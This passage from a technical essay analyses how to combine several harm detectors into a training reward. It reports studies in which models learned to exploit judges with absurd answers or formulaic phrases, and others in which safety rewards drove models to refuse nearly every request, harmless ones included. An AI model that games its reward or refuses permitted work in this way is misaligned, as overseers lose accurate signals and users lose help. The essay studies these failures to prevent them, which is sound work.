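An answer with one flag should be penalised only if the threshold is below 7.3%, so the any-flag rule is right when a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false flag. The all-must-flag rule is right when a false flag is more than about six times as bad as a miss. Between those points, the majority vote is best. If a miss is more than about 960 times as bad as a false flag, even an answer with no flags is too risky to leave unpenalised, and the developer needs better detectors, because no rule for combining these three is safe enough.

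Different harms can therefore need different rules in the same training run. For instructions on making a nerve agent, a developer might count one miss as equal to 100 false flags. The threshold is then about 1%, and a flag from any detector should count. For insults, a miss and a false flag might be equally bad, which makes a majority vote the better choice. For mild swearing in fiction, where a false flag could spoil a good story and a miss does little damage, the developer might reasonably act only when every detector agrees.

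A flag is weaker evidence of harm when harmful answers are rare, so the best rule also changes as the model improves. If half the answers are harmful, the any-flag rule is right whenever a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false flag. Once only 1% are harmful, a miss has to be more than about 140 times as bad, so the rule would no longer suit even the nerve-agent example. Böttcher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for pairs of medical tests, where requiring both to be positive works best for rare conditions and requiring only one works best for common ones. In training, unlike in medicine, harmful answers may be rare only because the reward has been penalising them, so a developer who relaxes the rule needs to check that they don't come back.

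All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Some patients have a 40% chance of illness, above the treatment threshold of one third, but an overconfident model estimates 22.9%, so they go untreated. Lowering the threshold from one half to one third would reduce the expected loss by 17.4% with accurate probabilities, but would not reduce it with the overconfident ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that if the threshold never moves, a score needs to be accurate only at that threshold. A developer who uses several thresholds for several harms needs calibration across the whole range.

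Classifiers that are good at separating harmful from harmless text don't necessarily produce accurate probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard and Qwen3Guard ranked among the best at separating the two, but lower on how close their probabilities were to the labels.

Doubling the penalty for harm, by changing the reward from 1 − p to 1 − 2p, has no effect in group-relative training. The training rescales the rewards within each group, so every answer gets exactly the same advantage as before. The seriousness of harm can affect training only if the developer applies a threshold or a curve to p, or combines p with something else, such as a score for helpfulness or for another harm. A threshold has the disadvantage of giving many answers the same reward.

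### The four answers under each rule

In the earlier example, a model wrote a plain helpful answer, a disputed answer that only detector C scored as harmful, a refusal, and a clearly harmful answer. Each cell in the table below gives the reward, then the advantage in group-relative training.

| Answer | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain helpful answer | 0.93 / +0.79 | 0.90 / +0.89 | 0.95 / +0.58 |
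| Disputed answer | 0.60 / −0.17 | 0.10 / −0.94 | 0.90 / +0.43 |
| Refusal | 0.99 / +0.95 | 0.99 / +1.10 | 0.99 / +0.71 |
| Harmful answer | 0.12 / −1.56 | 0.05 / −1.05 | 0.20 / −1.72 |

Taking the maximum gives the disputed answer almost as low a reward as the harmful one. Taking the minimum gives it almost as high a reward as the plain helpful answer, and training makes it more likely. With the mean, training makes it slightly less likely.

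Taking the maximum gives the disputed answer a low reward, but it penalizes the harmful answer less than taking the mean does (−1.05 compared with −1.56). The low reward for the disputed answer lowers the group's average reward and widens the spread, so the harmful answer stands out less. Scoring each answer cautiously can therefore weaken the training pressure against the worst answer in a group.

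The refusal ranks first under all three rules because it contains nothing for any detector to flag. A reward for helpfulness can fix this, but changing the rule can't.

The difference between the rules almost disappears when the model stops writing the harmful answer, as happened earlier with the soft label and the worst-off rule. In a group of the other three answers, the disputed answer's advantage is −1.40 under the mean, −1.41 under the maximum and −1.27 under the minimum. Without division by the standard deviation, the figures would be −0.24, −0.56 and −0.05. A developer who chooses the minimum to protect disputed answers may therefore find that it protects them only while the model still produces something worse.

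### Between the mean and the maximum

Some formulas let the developer choose how much weight to give the most alarmed detector. They usually work with rewards, which for the disputed answer are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Coste and colleagues subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean reward − λ × variance of the rewards

Here λ (lambda) is a number that the developer chooses. At zero, the formula gives the mean, and higher values penalise disagreement more.

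Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a related formula from a kind of game. An adversary tries to make the reward as low as possible by shifting weight towards the detectors that gave the lowest rewards. Moving away from equal weights has a price, which is β (beta) times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

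reward = −β × log(mean of exp(−reward ÷ β))

This is the entropic formula. For the disputed answer at β = 1, the adversary puts 51% of the weight on detector C, and the reward is 0.53. At β = 0.1, the adversary puts more than 99% of the weight on C, and the reward is 0.21. As β grows, the penalty for shifting the weights increases and the result approaches the mean reward, 0.6. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest reward, 0.1, which is the maximum-harm rule.

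Reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic version, which Hahami and colleagues derive from Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward. It gives the disputed answer a reward of 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.82 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the highest reward, 0.9, which is what the minimum-harm rule gives.

If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the entropic formula equals the variance penalty with λ = 1 ÷ (2β). When three detectors split two against one, the rewards are far from a bell curve, and the two formulas can give very different results.

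| Formula and answer | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, disputed answer | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Entropic, harmful answer | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Variance penalty, disputed answer | 0.59 | 0.51 | −0.35 |
| Variance penalty, harmful answer | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives the disputed answer −0.35, even though no detector gave it less than 0.1. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with a panel of ten. It has a worse consequence in this example, because the harmful answer now gets a higher reward than the disputed one. The detectors agree that the harmful answer is bad, so it has little variance to penalise. This reversal happens whenever β is below about 0.19. (Coste and colleagues calculate the variance slightly differently, which would give the disputed answer −0.03 at the same λ and leave the order reversed.)

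The entropic formula can't reverse the order in this way, since raising any detector's reward raises the result. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small panels, because the entropic formula also depends on finer details of the distribution that can't be estimated from a few scores. But the variance is hard to estimate too, since by their formula its typical error is about 71% of its value with five models and would be 100% with three. For harm scores between 0 and 1, the entropic formula looks safer, because its result stays between the lowest reward and the mean.

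With either formula, the developer still has to choose how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point, though they accept that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't match. With the penalty weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the disputed answer would get 0.14, close to what it would get under the maximum-harm rule. A developer who followed this suggestion could adopt a very cautious rule without meaning to.

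### One uncertain harm or several different ones

The entropic formula assumes that each answer has one true reward, which the detectors estimate imperfectly. This assumption fits well with the panels Coste and colleagues built. They trained five copies of one reward model on the same data and changed only the random starting values and the order of the examples, so any disagreement between the copies came from chance in training.

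Perspective and Llama Guard can disagree about a polite guide to making a gun because Perspective measures insult and Llama Guard measures unsafe content such as weapons advice. Their scores are therefore poorly described as estimates of one true value, and the gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty.

Averaging works worst when only one of many classifiers detects a harm. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) warns that a critically low reward on one dimension can disappear among slightly positive ones. Suppose a weapons detector gives a gun guide a harm score of 0.90 and nine detectors for other harms each give it 0.05. The mean harm is only 0.135, and each irrelevant detector the developer adds lowers it further, making the guide look safer.

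For separate harms, the useful quantity is the probability that the answer is acceptable in every respect. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for helpfulness and harmlessness by adding the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them. In one example, an answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Adding the usual Bradley–Terry rewards makes the two answers equal, because the 99% makes up for the 45%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced answer gets the higher score.

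If detectors A, B and C covered three different harms, the disputed answer's chance of being acceptable would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, slightly below the 0.10 from the maximum-harm rule. Using the logarithm of this product as the reward, instead of the product itself, affects training. In the group of four answers, the disputed answer's advantage is −0.91 with the product and −0.07 with the logarithm, because the logarithm puts the harmful answer much further below the others.

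Multiplication assumes that, for a given answer, the judgements on different properties are independent. This assumption fails when detectors measure the same harm. If three detectors each give an answer a 30% chance of being an insult, multiplication puts its chance of being acceptable at only 34%, although each detector puts it at 70%.

A mixed panel therefore needs two steps. The first combines the detectors for each harm into one probability, using labelled flag patterns where possible and a calibrated mean or the entropic formula otherwise. The second combines these probabilities across harms with the maximum or the product. If A and B detect insults and C is the only weapons detector, the disputed answer scores 0.15 for insults and 0.90 for weapons, and the final harm is 0.90 by the maximum or 0.915 by the product. If all three detect weapons advice, the same detector scores might reasonably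 give 0.40.

The second step makes false flags build up across categories. If a panel covers 13 harms and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers for each, it will flag about 12% of harmless answers for at least one harm, assuming the errors are independent. Thresholds based on how much damage each kind of error does can limit this by requiring more evidence for milder harms.

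## What training does to a panel of detectors

The error rates in the previous part describe answers a model wrote before training on the panel's scores. Training changes what the model writes, and any mistake that earns a high reward becomes more common.

In the earlier example, three detectors err independently and together miss 0.8% of harmful answers. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 0 if any of them flags it and 1 otherwise, 10% of the starting model's answers are harmful, and the KL penalty has a weight τ of 0.2. By the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the probability of an unflagged answer relative to a flagged one by about 148. Harmful answers fall from 10% of the total to 0.2%, but 54% of those that remain get past all three detectors, up from 0.8% before training, even though the detectors haven't changed.

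The result is much worse on a prompt that the model nearly always answers harmfully. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmless and unflagged, eight are harmful and unflagged, and the panel flags the rest. After the same training, about 6% of the answers are harmless and unflagged, and 51% are harmful and unflagged.

### Models steered away from one toxicity classifier

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways of making a model less toxic. They removed from its training text documents that the classifier Perspective scored as highly toxic, discarded outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and used a third classifier to steer the model as it wrote. They then had the model continue thousands of text openings 25 times each, and measured the share of openings with at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5.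 With all three methods together, that share fell from 87% to 8% for toxic openings and from 44% to 1% for the others.

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after strong detoxification, they disagreed more often with Perspective's remaining high scores, so Perspective became less useful for guiding further improvement. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a larger share of flags are false when toxic text is rare. The model also became worse at writing about marginalised groups, even when the text was positive, and at writing in their dialects.

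Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured a similar harm using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger steering widened the gap. With another method, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Xu and colleagues also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

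Xu and colleagues blame the labels that the classifiers learned from. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the groups' names with toxicity. The bias appeared even though Xu and colleagues had removed disputed comments, which they defined as those that 10% to 50% of annotators called toxic. That makes sense if most annotators misjudge a comment the same way, because the comment then doesn't look disputed.

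Neither team used reinforcement learning, and their models were small by today's standards, but a reward from the same classifiers would still push a model in the same direction. A panel wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since detectors trained on similarly biased labels would all penalise the same harmless text.

### Which mistakes a model exploits first

A detector may have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) looked for a way to predict which ones a model will exploit. They used GRPO to train a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the only judge of whether an answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of these answers, they multiplied how often the model wrote it before training by how often the judge wrongly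 accepted it.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest product took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six.

The judge's overall accuracy did not show how exploitable it was. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version that other researchers had trained further, raising its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the original in only one.

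The researchers had planted the patterns, so the experiment is limited evidence of how common such failures are. The untreated model had written the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first trained it to write them more often. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and an accepted trick stands out from the other answers in its group. For harm detectors, the equivalent of a hard problem is a prompt that the model nearly always answers harmfully.

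Lyu and colleagues tested single judges, but their reasoning also applies to a panel. A pattern spreads when it passes more often than the average answer in its group. Suppose each of three detectors wrongly passes a certain kind of harmful answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to reject an answer, the pattern passes 22% of the time. If all three detectors must flag it, the pattern passes 94% of the time. On a prompt where half of all answers pass, the pattern becomes rarer under the first rule and spreads under the second. But if the detectors all make the same mistakes, the pattern passes 60% of the time and spreads under both rules.

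Fixing one weakness may only lead the model to exploit another. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and each time the model exploited a different one.

### What panels of reward models prevent

Most experiments on training against a panel use reward models that score general answer quality. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model (7 billion parameters), instead of people, as their measure of true quality. They had it label the better answer in each of about 46,000 pairs, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They then optimised a language model against the five, using the mean reward, the lowest reward (which corresponds to the maximum-harm rule) or the mean with a variance penalty, and scored the results with the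 large model.

One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the panel picks the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model, but it can search very hard, and here n went up to 12,500. Compared with a single reward model, panels improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with reversed labels. With reversed labels, quality eventually fell as n increased when the panel used the mean, but not when it used either of the two cautious rules.

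In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced this decline but couldn't prevent it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which made the final model considerably worse.

The experiment probably makes panels look more effective than they are, though. The model that supplied the labels also graded the results, so the labels contained random mistakes but no consistent bias. A panel can average out random mistakes more easily than a bias that runs through all its training data.

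Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their scores matched human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to different summaries more than half the time.

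Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A developer who measures disagreement only on the starting model's answers may therefore underestimate how much the reward models will disagree after training.

The researchers then built panels of five. They used best-of-n sampling to choose the summary with the highest mean reward, then measured how often an evaluator preferred it to one from the starting model.

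| Source of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

The choice of rule made little difference. Taking the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest reward did worse overall. Cautious rules had a slight advantage on summaries when the reward models were small. This doesn't quite contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that the mean failed only when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

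Panels didn't stop the model from exploiting habits that every member rewarded. When the reward was for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers so far from the text the reward models had learned from that they all made the same errors.

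### Shared errors and detector-specific errors

Afrin and Shihab separate the two kinds of mistake mathematically. In their simplest model, the error of detector j on an answer is

error of detector j = c + uⱼ

where c is the error that all the detectors share on that answer and uⱼ is specific to detector j. If these parts are unrelated, the error of the panel's mean score has the variance

Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ J

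for J detectors. The detectors' disagreement, measured as the average variance of their scores around the panel's mean, is

Var(u) × (J − 1) ÷ J

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. Adding detectors reduces the effect of their specific errors on the mean, but not the effect of the shared error.

Suppose one panel has similarly trained detectors and another has more varied ones. The table gives all errors as standard deviations on the scale from 0 to 1.

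| | Similar detectors | Varied detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Each detector's specific error | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement among three | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Error of the mean of three | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Error of the mean of 30 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The mean of three similar detectors has a larger error than the mean of three varied ones, even though each similar detector is slightly more accurate on its own. Averaging 30 similar detectors instead of three barely reduces the error. The similar detectors look more reliable because they rarely disagree.

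The scores alone aren't enough to determine c, because a dangerous answer that every detector underrates can get the same scores as a nearly harmless one.

The variance penalty doesn't correct for shared errors either. It lowers the reward only for answers with large errors specific to individual detectors. Over a long training run, it could even push a model towards answers that all the detectors misjudge in the same way, since it doesn't penalize those answers.

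Searching through more answers makes any remaining error worse. If a panel picks the best of K answers, Afrin and Shihab show that its error on the chosen answer, in the direction that favours it, averages at most

standard deviation of the mean's error × √(2 × ln K)

provided that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve. For the three similar detectors, the limit is 0.42 with eight answers and 0.60 with 64. The formula assumes that the detectors' errors stay equally large as the search goes on, so it doesn't cover a full training run, where each update can move the model towards answers that the detectors judge less well.

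Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on mathematics questions, with 32 candidate answers to each. Choosing the answer with the highest mean reward gave a correct answer for 10% of the questions, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. None of the five other methods they tried, including using the lowest reward and penalizing disagreement, was clearly better. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only about 3% of its answers were correct, so the test could have missed small differences between the methods.

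*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a panel uses the mean and each new reward model comes from the same random process, such as another training run, the errors specific to each one average out as the panel grows. The result approaches the model that the shared part alone would produce. That is the ideal model if the reward models have no shared bias, but if they do, a larger panel only makes the biased result more certain.

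The exact solution given earlier shows how much a larger panel helps with each kind of error. Suppose again that τ is 0.1 and two equally good answers start out equally likely. If one detector in a panel of three scores one answer's harm 0.3 too low, the mean is off by 0.1 and that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. If one detector in a panel of ten makes this mistake, the ratio is only 1.35. But if every detector makes it, the ratio is about 20, whatever the size of the panel. Like the proof, these figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on panels, and in their other tests, GRPO fell well short of the theoretical limit.

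### Four evaluators whose reward kept rising

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show shared errors taking over during reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. An evaluator, at first the model itself, read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

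At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators: the model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. Averaging their rewards made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

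Their formula averages logarithms of probabilities, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. This was already more cautious than an ordinary mean, because one low score can pull it down sharply. If three evaluators give an answer a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary mean is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.29. This caution is useful only while at least one evaluator still gives a bad answer a low score.

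Giving the evaluator a small amount of outside information worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and fell only slightly when it saw 1%. This method is harder to apply to harm, because whether a reply is harmful often depends on its wording, whereas a mathematics problem has a correct answer before the model replies. It may be possible for prompts where a developer knows in advance what an acceptable answer must leave out, such as the steps for making a particular weapon.

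### When the combination itself causes the hacking

A model can also exploit the way a developer combines rewards, even if each reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40 in one run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers. On three mathematics tests, one model's average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. Giving more weight to whichever reward was lagging, unstable or no longer improving raised accuracy to 60.7%.

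Li, Woo and colleagues prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) that this can happen in a simplified model of training with two yes-or-no rewards, one for brevity and one for correctness. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward but never the correctness reward, while a careful solution never earns the brevity reward but earns the correctness reward 90% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for solving the problem carefully. Training therefore ends with the model guessing, even if it mostly gave careful solutions at the start.

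The proof covers any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives some credit for earning just one of them. The mean and the minimum-harm rule both do this. The maximum-harm rule gives credit only when the answer earns every reward, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

In one experiment, a model trained with a brevity reward added to a correctness reward solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts. When brevity was rewarded only for correct answers, the figure was 58.1%. Reducing the weight of the brevity reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

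These rewards measured different goals, so the results don't show what happens when several detectors judge the same harm. The setup is closer to a panel that covers many harms alongside a judge of helpfulness. Suppose a developer averages one helpfulness score with 13 harm-based rewards, each equal to one minus a detector's harm score. A refusal with a harm score of 0.01 from each detector and a helpfulness score of 0 gets a reward of 0.92. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets less than that if its average harm score exceeds 0.08. The model would therefore learn to refuse borderline requests even if all 13 detectors were accurate.

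Li and colleagues would give credit for helpfulness only when an answer is safe. A safe, useful answer then earns more than a refusal, and a harmful one earns nothing. But they choose which reward comes first by training briefly on each one alone and picking the one that changes the model least. Training on a harm detector alone can change a model drastically, as the Qwen team's 96.6% refusal rate shows, so this procedure might put helpfulness first and reward a useful but harmful answer above a refusal. A developer would do better to set the order by hand, with safety first.

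### Choosing the panel and keeping one detector out

A panel needs detectors with different weaknesses, and choosing detectors from different companies doesn't guarantee that. Rentschler and Roberts used evaluators from several developers, and the trained model still fooled them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning, but the gain was modest. For harm detectors, using different annotators may matter more, since Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. The most useful addition to a panel is therefore probably a detector that covers the same harm but has a different base model and different annotators.

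Before training, a developer can also look for weaknesses that the model is likely to exploit. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs, were enough to identify every pattern that could take over, but they already knew which patterns to look for. With harm detectors, people would need to read answers that the whole panel passes, especially answers to dangerous prompts, and group the harmful ones by what they have in common.

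During and after training, the developer needs a detector that plays no part in the reward. If the panel's harm scores fall while this held-out detector's scores rise, the model may be exploiting the panel. This check is useful only if the held-out detector has different weaknesses from the panel. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their results with two models, one trained on the same preference data as their panel and one that had never seen it. Grading with the second revealed more reward hacking. Welbl and colleagues avoided filtering outputs with Perspective because they used it for grading. But they trained their filter on Civil Comments, whose labels closely resemble Perspective's, so the two probably shared some errors.

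Holding out a detector makes the panel smaller, which raises the error of its mean, but the increase is smaller when the detectors share more of their error. In the earlier example, going from three detectors to two raises the error from 0.208 to 0.212 if the detectors are similar, and from 0.15 to 0.18 if they are varied. The panel of similar detectors therefore loses less accuracy by holding one out, and it is also the panel that most needs an outside check. However, a held-out detector that resembles the others makes a poor check.

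The held-out detector's mistakes can look like shared errors in the panel, just as wrong labels can. Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two outside evaluators whose errors are unrelated. For each answer, the developer subtracts each evaluator's score from the panel's mean, which gives one list of apparent errors per evaluator. The covariance between the two lists estimates the variance of the panel's real error, because the evaluators' mistakes cancel on average.

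The correction worked in simulations, but finding two suitable evaluators is difficult. Two that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which means they tended slightly towards opposite rankings on the open-ended prompts. Harm usually has to be judged in open-ended text, so a developer should have people label some of the trained model's answers instead of relying on held-out detectors alone.

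### The missing experiment with harm detectors

A search of research published since 2025 found no experiment that trained one model on several harm detectors and compared different ways of aggregating their scores. The closest is the single-detector run in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, described earlier. WildGuard, a separate detector, rated the trained model's safety and measured its refusal rate, and a much larger Qwen model gave a second safety rating. WildGuard was probably the more independent check, because the larger model came from the same company as the trained model and the detector used to train it.

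The evidence from general reward models may not fully apply to harm detectors. Reward models trained on pairs of answers can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the lowest or middle reward in a panel is meaningless until a developer corrects for this. Harm detectors don't have that problem because they score each answer directly. They also differ more in their categories and content policies than five copies of one reward model do, so the errors specific to each detector may be larger and a panel may help more.

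The factual-accuracy task in Eisenstein and colleagues' study is a closer match to a panel of harm detectors, because its reward models also scored each answer for a single property. Panels helped least on that task. All the reward models gave higher scores to short summaries with few details, and the trained model learned to write them. Refusing is an equally easy way to get good scores from every harm detector. An experiment comparing aggregation rules would therefore need to count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers. Otherwise, a rule that taught the model to refuse everything would appear to be the best.

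## Treating disputed answers as a third class

Combining a panel's scores into one number with a mean, maximum or minimum hides whether the detectors disagreed. A developer can keep that information by giving disputed answers their own label and deciding separately how to reward it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a detector that does this labeling. The detector labels text "unsafe" if it is harmful in most situations, "safe" if it is harmless in most, and "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or if some applications would allow it and others would not. The Qwen team created the "controversial" label by making detectors disagree, and later used the finished detector as a reward.

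### Making the label

The team had about 1.19 million prompts and answers to train on, and several general-purpose Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled ones. Few examples were controversial, so the team found more in four steps:

1. They split the data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. On half A they trained a strict detector, which tends to call borderline text unsafe, and a loose one, which tends to call it safe.
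3. They ran both detectors on half B and marked a text "controversial" if the verdicts conflicted.
4. They repeated the process in reverse, training on half B and labelling half A.

Because of the split, no detector classified text it had been trained on. The strict and loose detectors were trained on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, but the report contradicts itself about which mix produced which detector. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples made a detector more permissive, then says that the strict detector had the extra safe examples.

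This procedure captures only one of the sources of disagreement described earlier. The strict and loose detectors have the same base model and learned from the same pool of labels, so they differ mainly in how readily they label text unsafe. If Qwen's labels leave out some kind of harm, both detectors will probably label text containing it safe, and the text won't be classed as controversial. A panel of detectors from different developers would reveal more of these gaps, and a developer could use the panel's disagreements in step 3 instead.

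The method takes little compute in training because the finished detector produces the third label itself in a single run per answer. An older detector, ShieldLM, also had a "controversial" label, but its developers assigned that label using hand-written rules.

### Reading the label strictly or loosely

Anyone who needs a yes-or-no verdict can count "controversial" as unsafe (the strict reading) or as safe (the loose one). According to Qwen, the label exists to allow this choice, because applications differ in what they tolerate.

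To measure the benefit, the team trained two 4-billion-parameter detectors, one with the label and one without it. The table gives each detector's average F1 scores on seven prompt benchmarks and seven answer benchmarks.

| Detector | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| Three classes, always strict | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| Three classes, always loose | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Three classes, better reading for each benchmark | 89.4 | 83.4 |

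For prompts, the third label helps only if the way disputed cases are counted changes with the benchmark. On ToxicChat, whose annotators were permissive, the two-class detector scores 71.1, while the three-class detector scores 80.9 under the loose reading, which counts disputed prompts as safe. Aegis has a stricter content policy, and the three-class detector scores 90.9 on it under the strict reading, which counts them as unsafe, but 75.3 under the loose one.

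The last row of the table makes the three-class detector look better than it should, because the team chose the better reading after seeing the results. The team also gave the three-class detector two attempts at each benchmark and the two-class detector only one. Tuning the two-class detector's threshold for each benchmark might have produced some of the same gain, but the team didn't report that comparison.

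A training reward usually scores answers, and for answers the gain from a third class is only 1.3 points. Most of that gain comes from reading the label strictly everywhere. The Qwen team suggests that prompts are different because some benchmark builders let a borderline prompt through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others want to block it. That difference matters less once there is an answer to judge.

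### A reward for "safe" and nothing else

The training experiment described earlier used Qwen3-4B, a small chat model that can answer directly or reason first in a "thinking" mode. The prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, which includes both plain and disguised harmful requests. After filtering, 13,700 examples remained for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers. The training method was related to GRPO and, like it, compares answers within a group. The first reward, called guard-only, was 1 if the detector labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe" and 0 otherwise, so controversial answers scored 0, the same as unsafe ones. The table compares this reward with the second, called hybrid, and adds the thinking-mode results and the larger Qwen model's safety ratings to the figures given earlier.

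| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The guard-only reward led to near-total refusal because refusals earn it more reliably than useful answers. Suppose the detector labels helpful answers to a borderline prompt "safe" 60% of the time, "controversial" 30% and "unsafe" 10%, and always labels refusals "safe". A helpful answer then earns 0.6 on average and a refusal earns 1. If controversial answers earned 0.5, the helpful answer's average would rise to 0.75, and if they earned 1, to 0.9. Refusals would still earn more, so increasing the reward for disputed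 answers could slow the drift towards refusal but not stop it.

The training prompts made this worse. They all came from the harmful categories, so they included no harmless requests that the model should have answered.

Other developers have had the same problem. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run at OpenAI in which the model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Its reward model had learned from answers ranked by human annotators, but the data contained too few low-ranked refusals of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a model could answer safely, on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 25.6% of them when trained with ordinary GRPO and 0.4% when trained with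 their own method, which treats safety and usefulness separately and also made the model safer.

### The hybrid reward and its missing definition

The hybrid reward uses WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness. The software applies the first line that fits:

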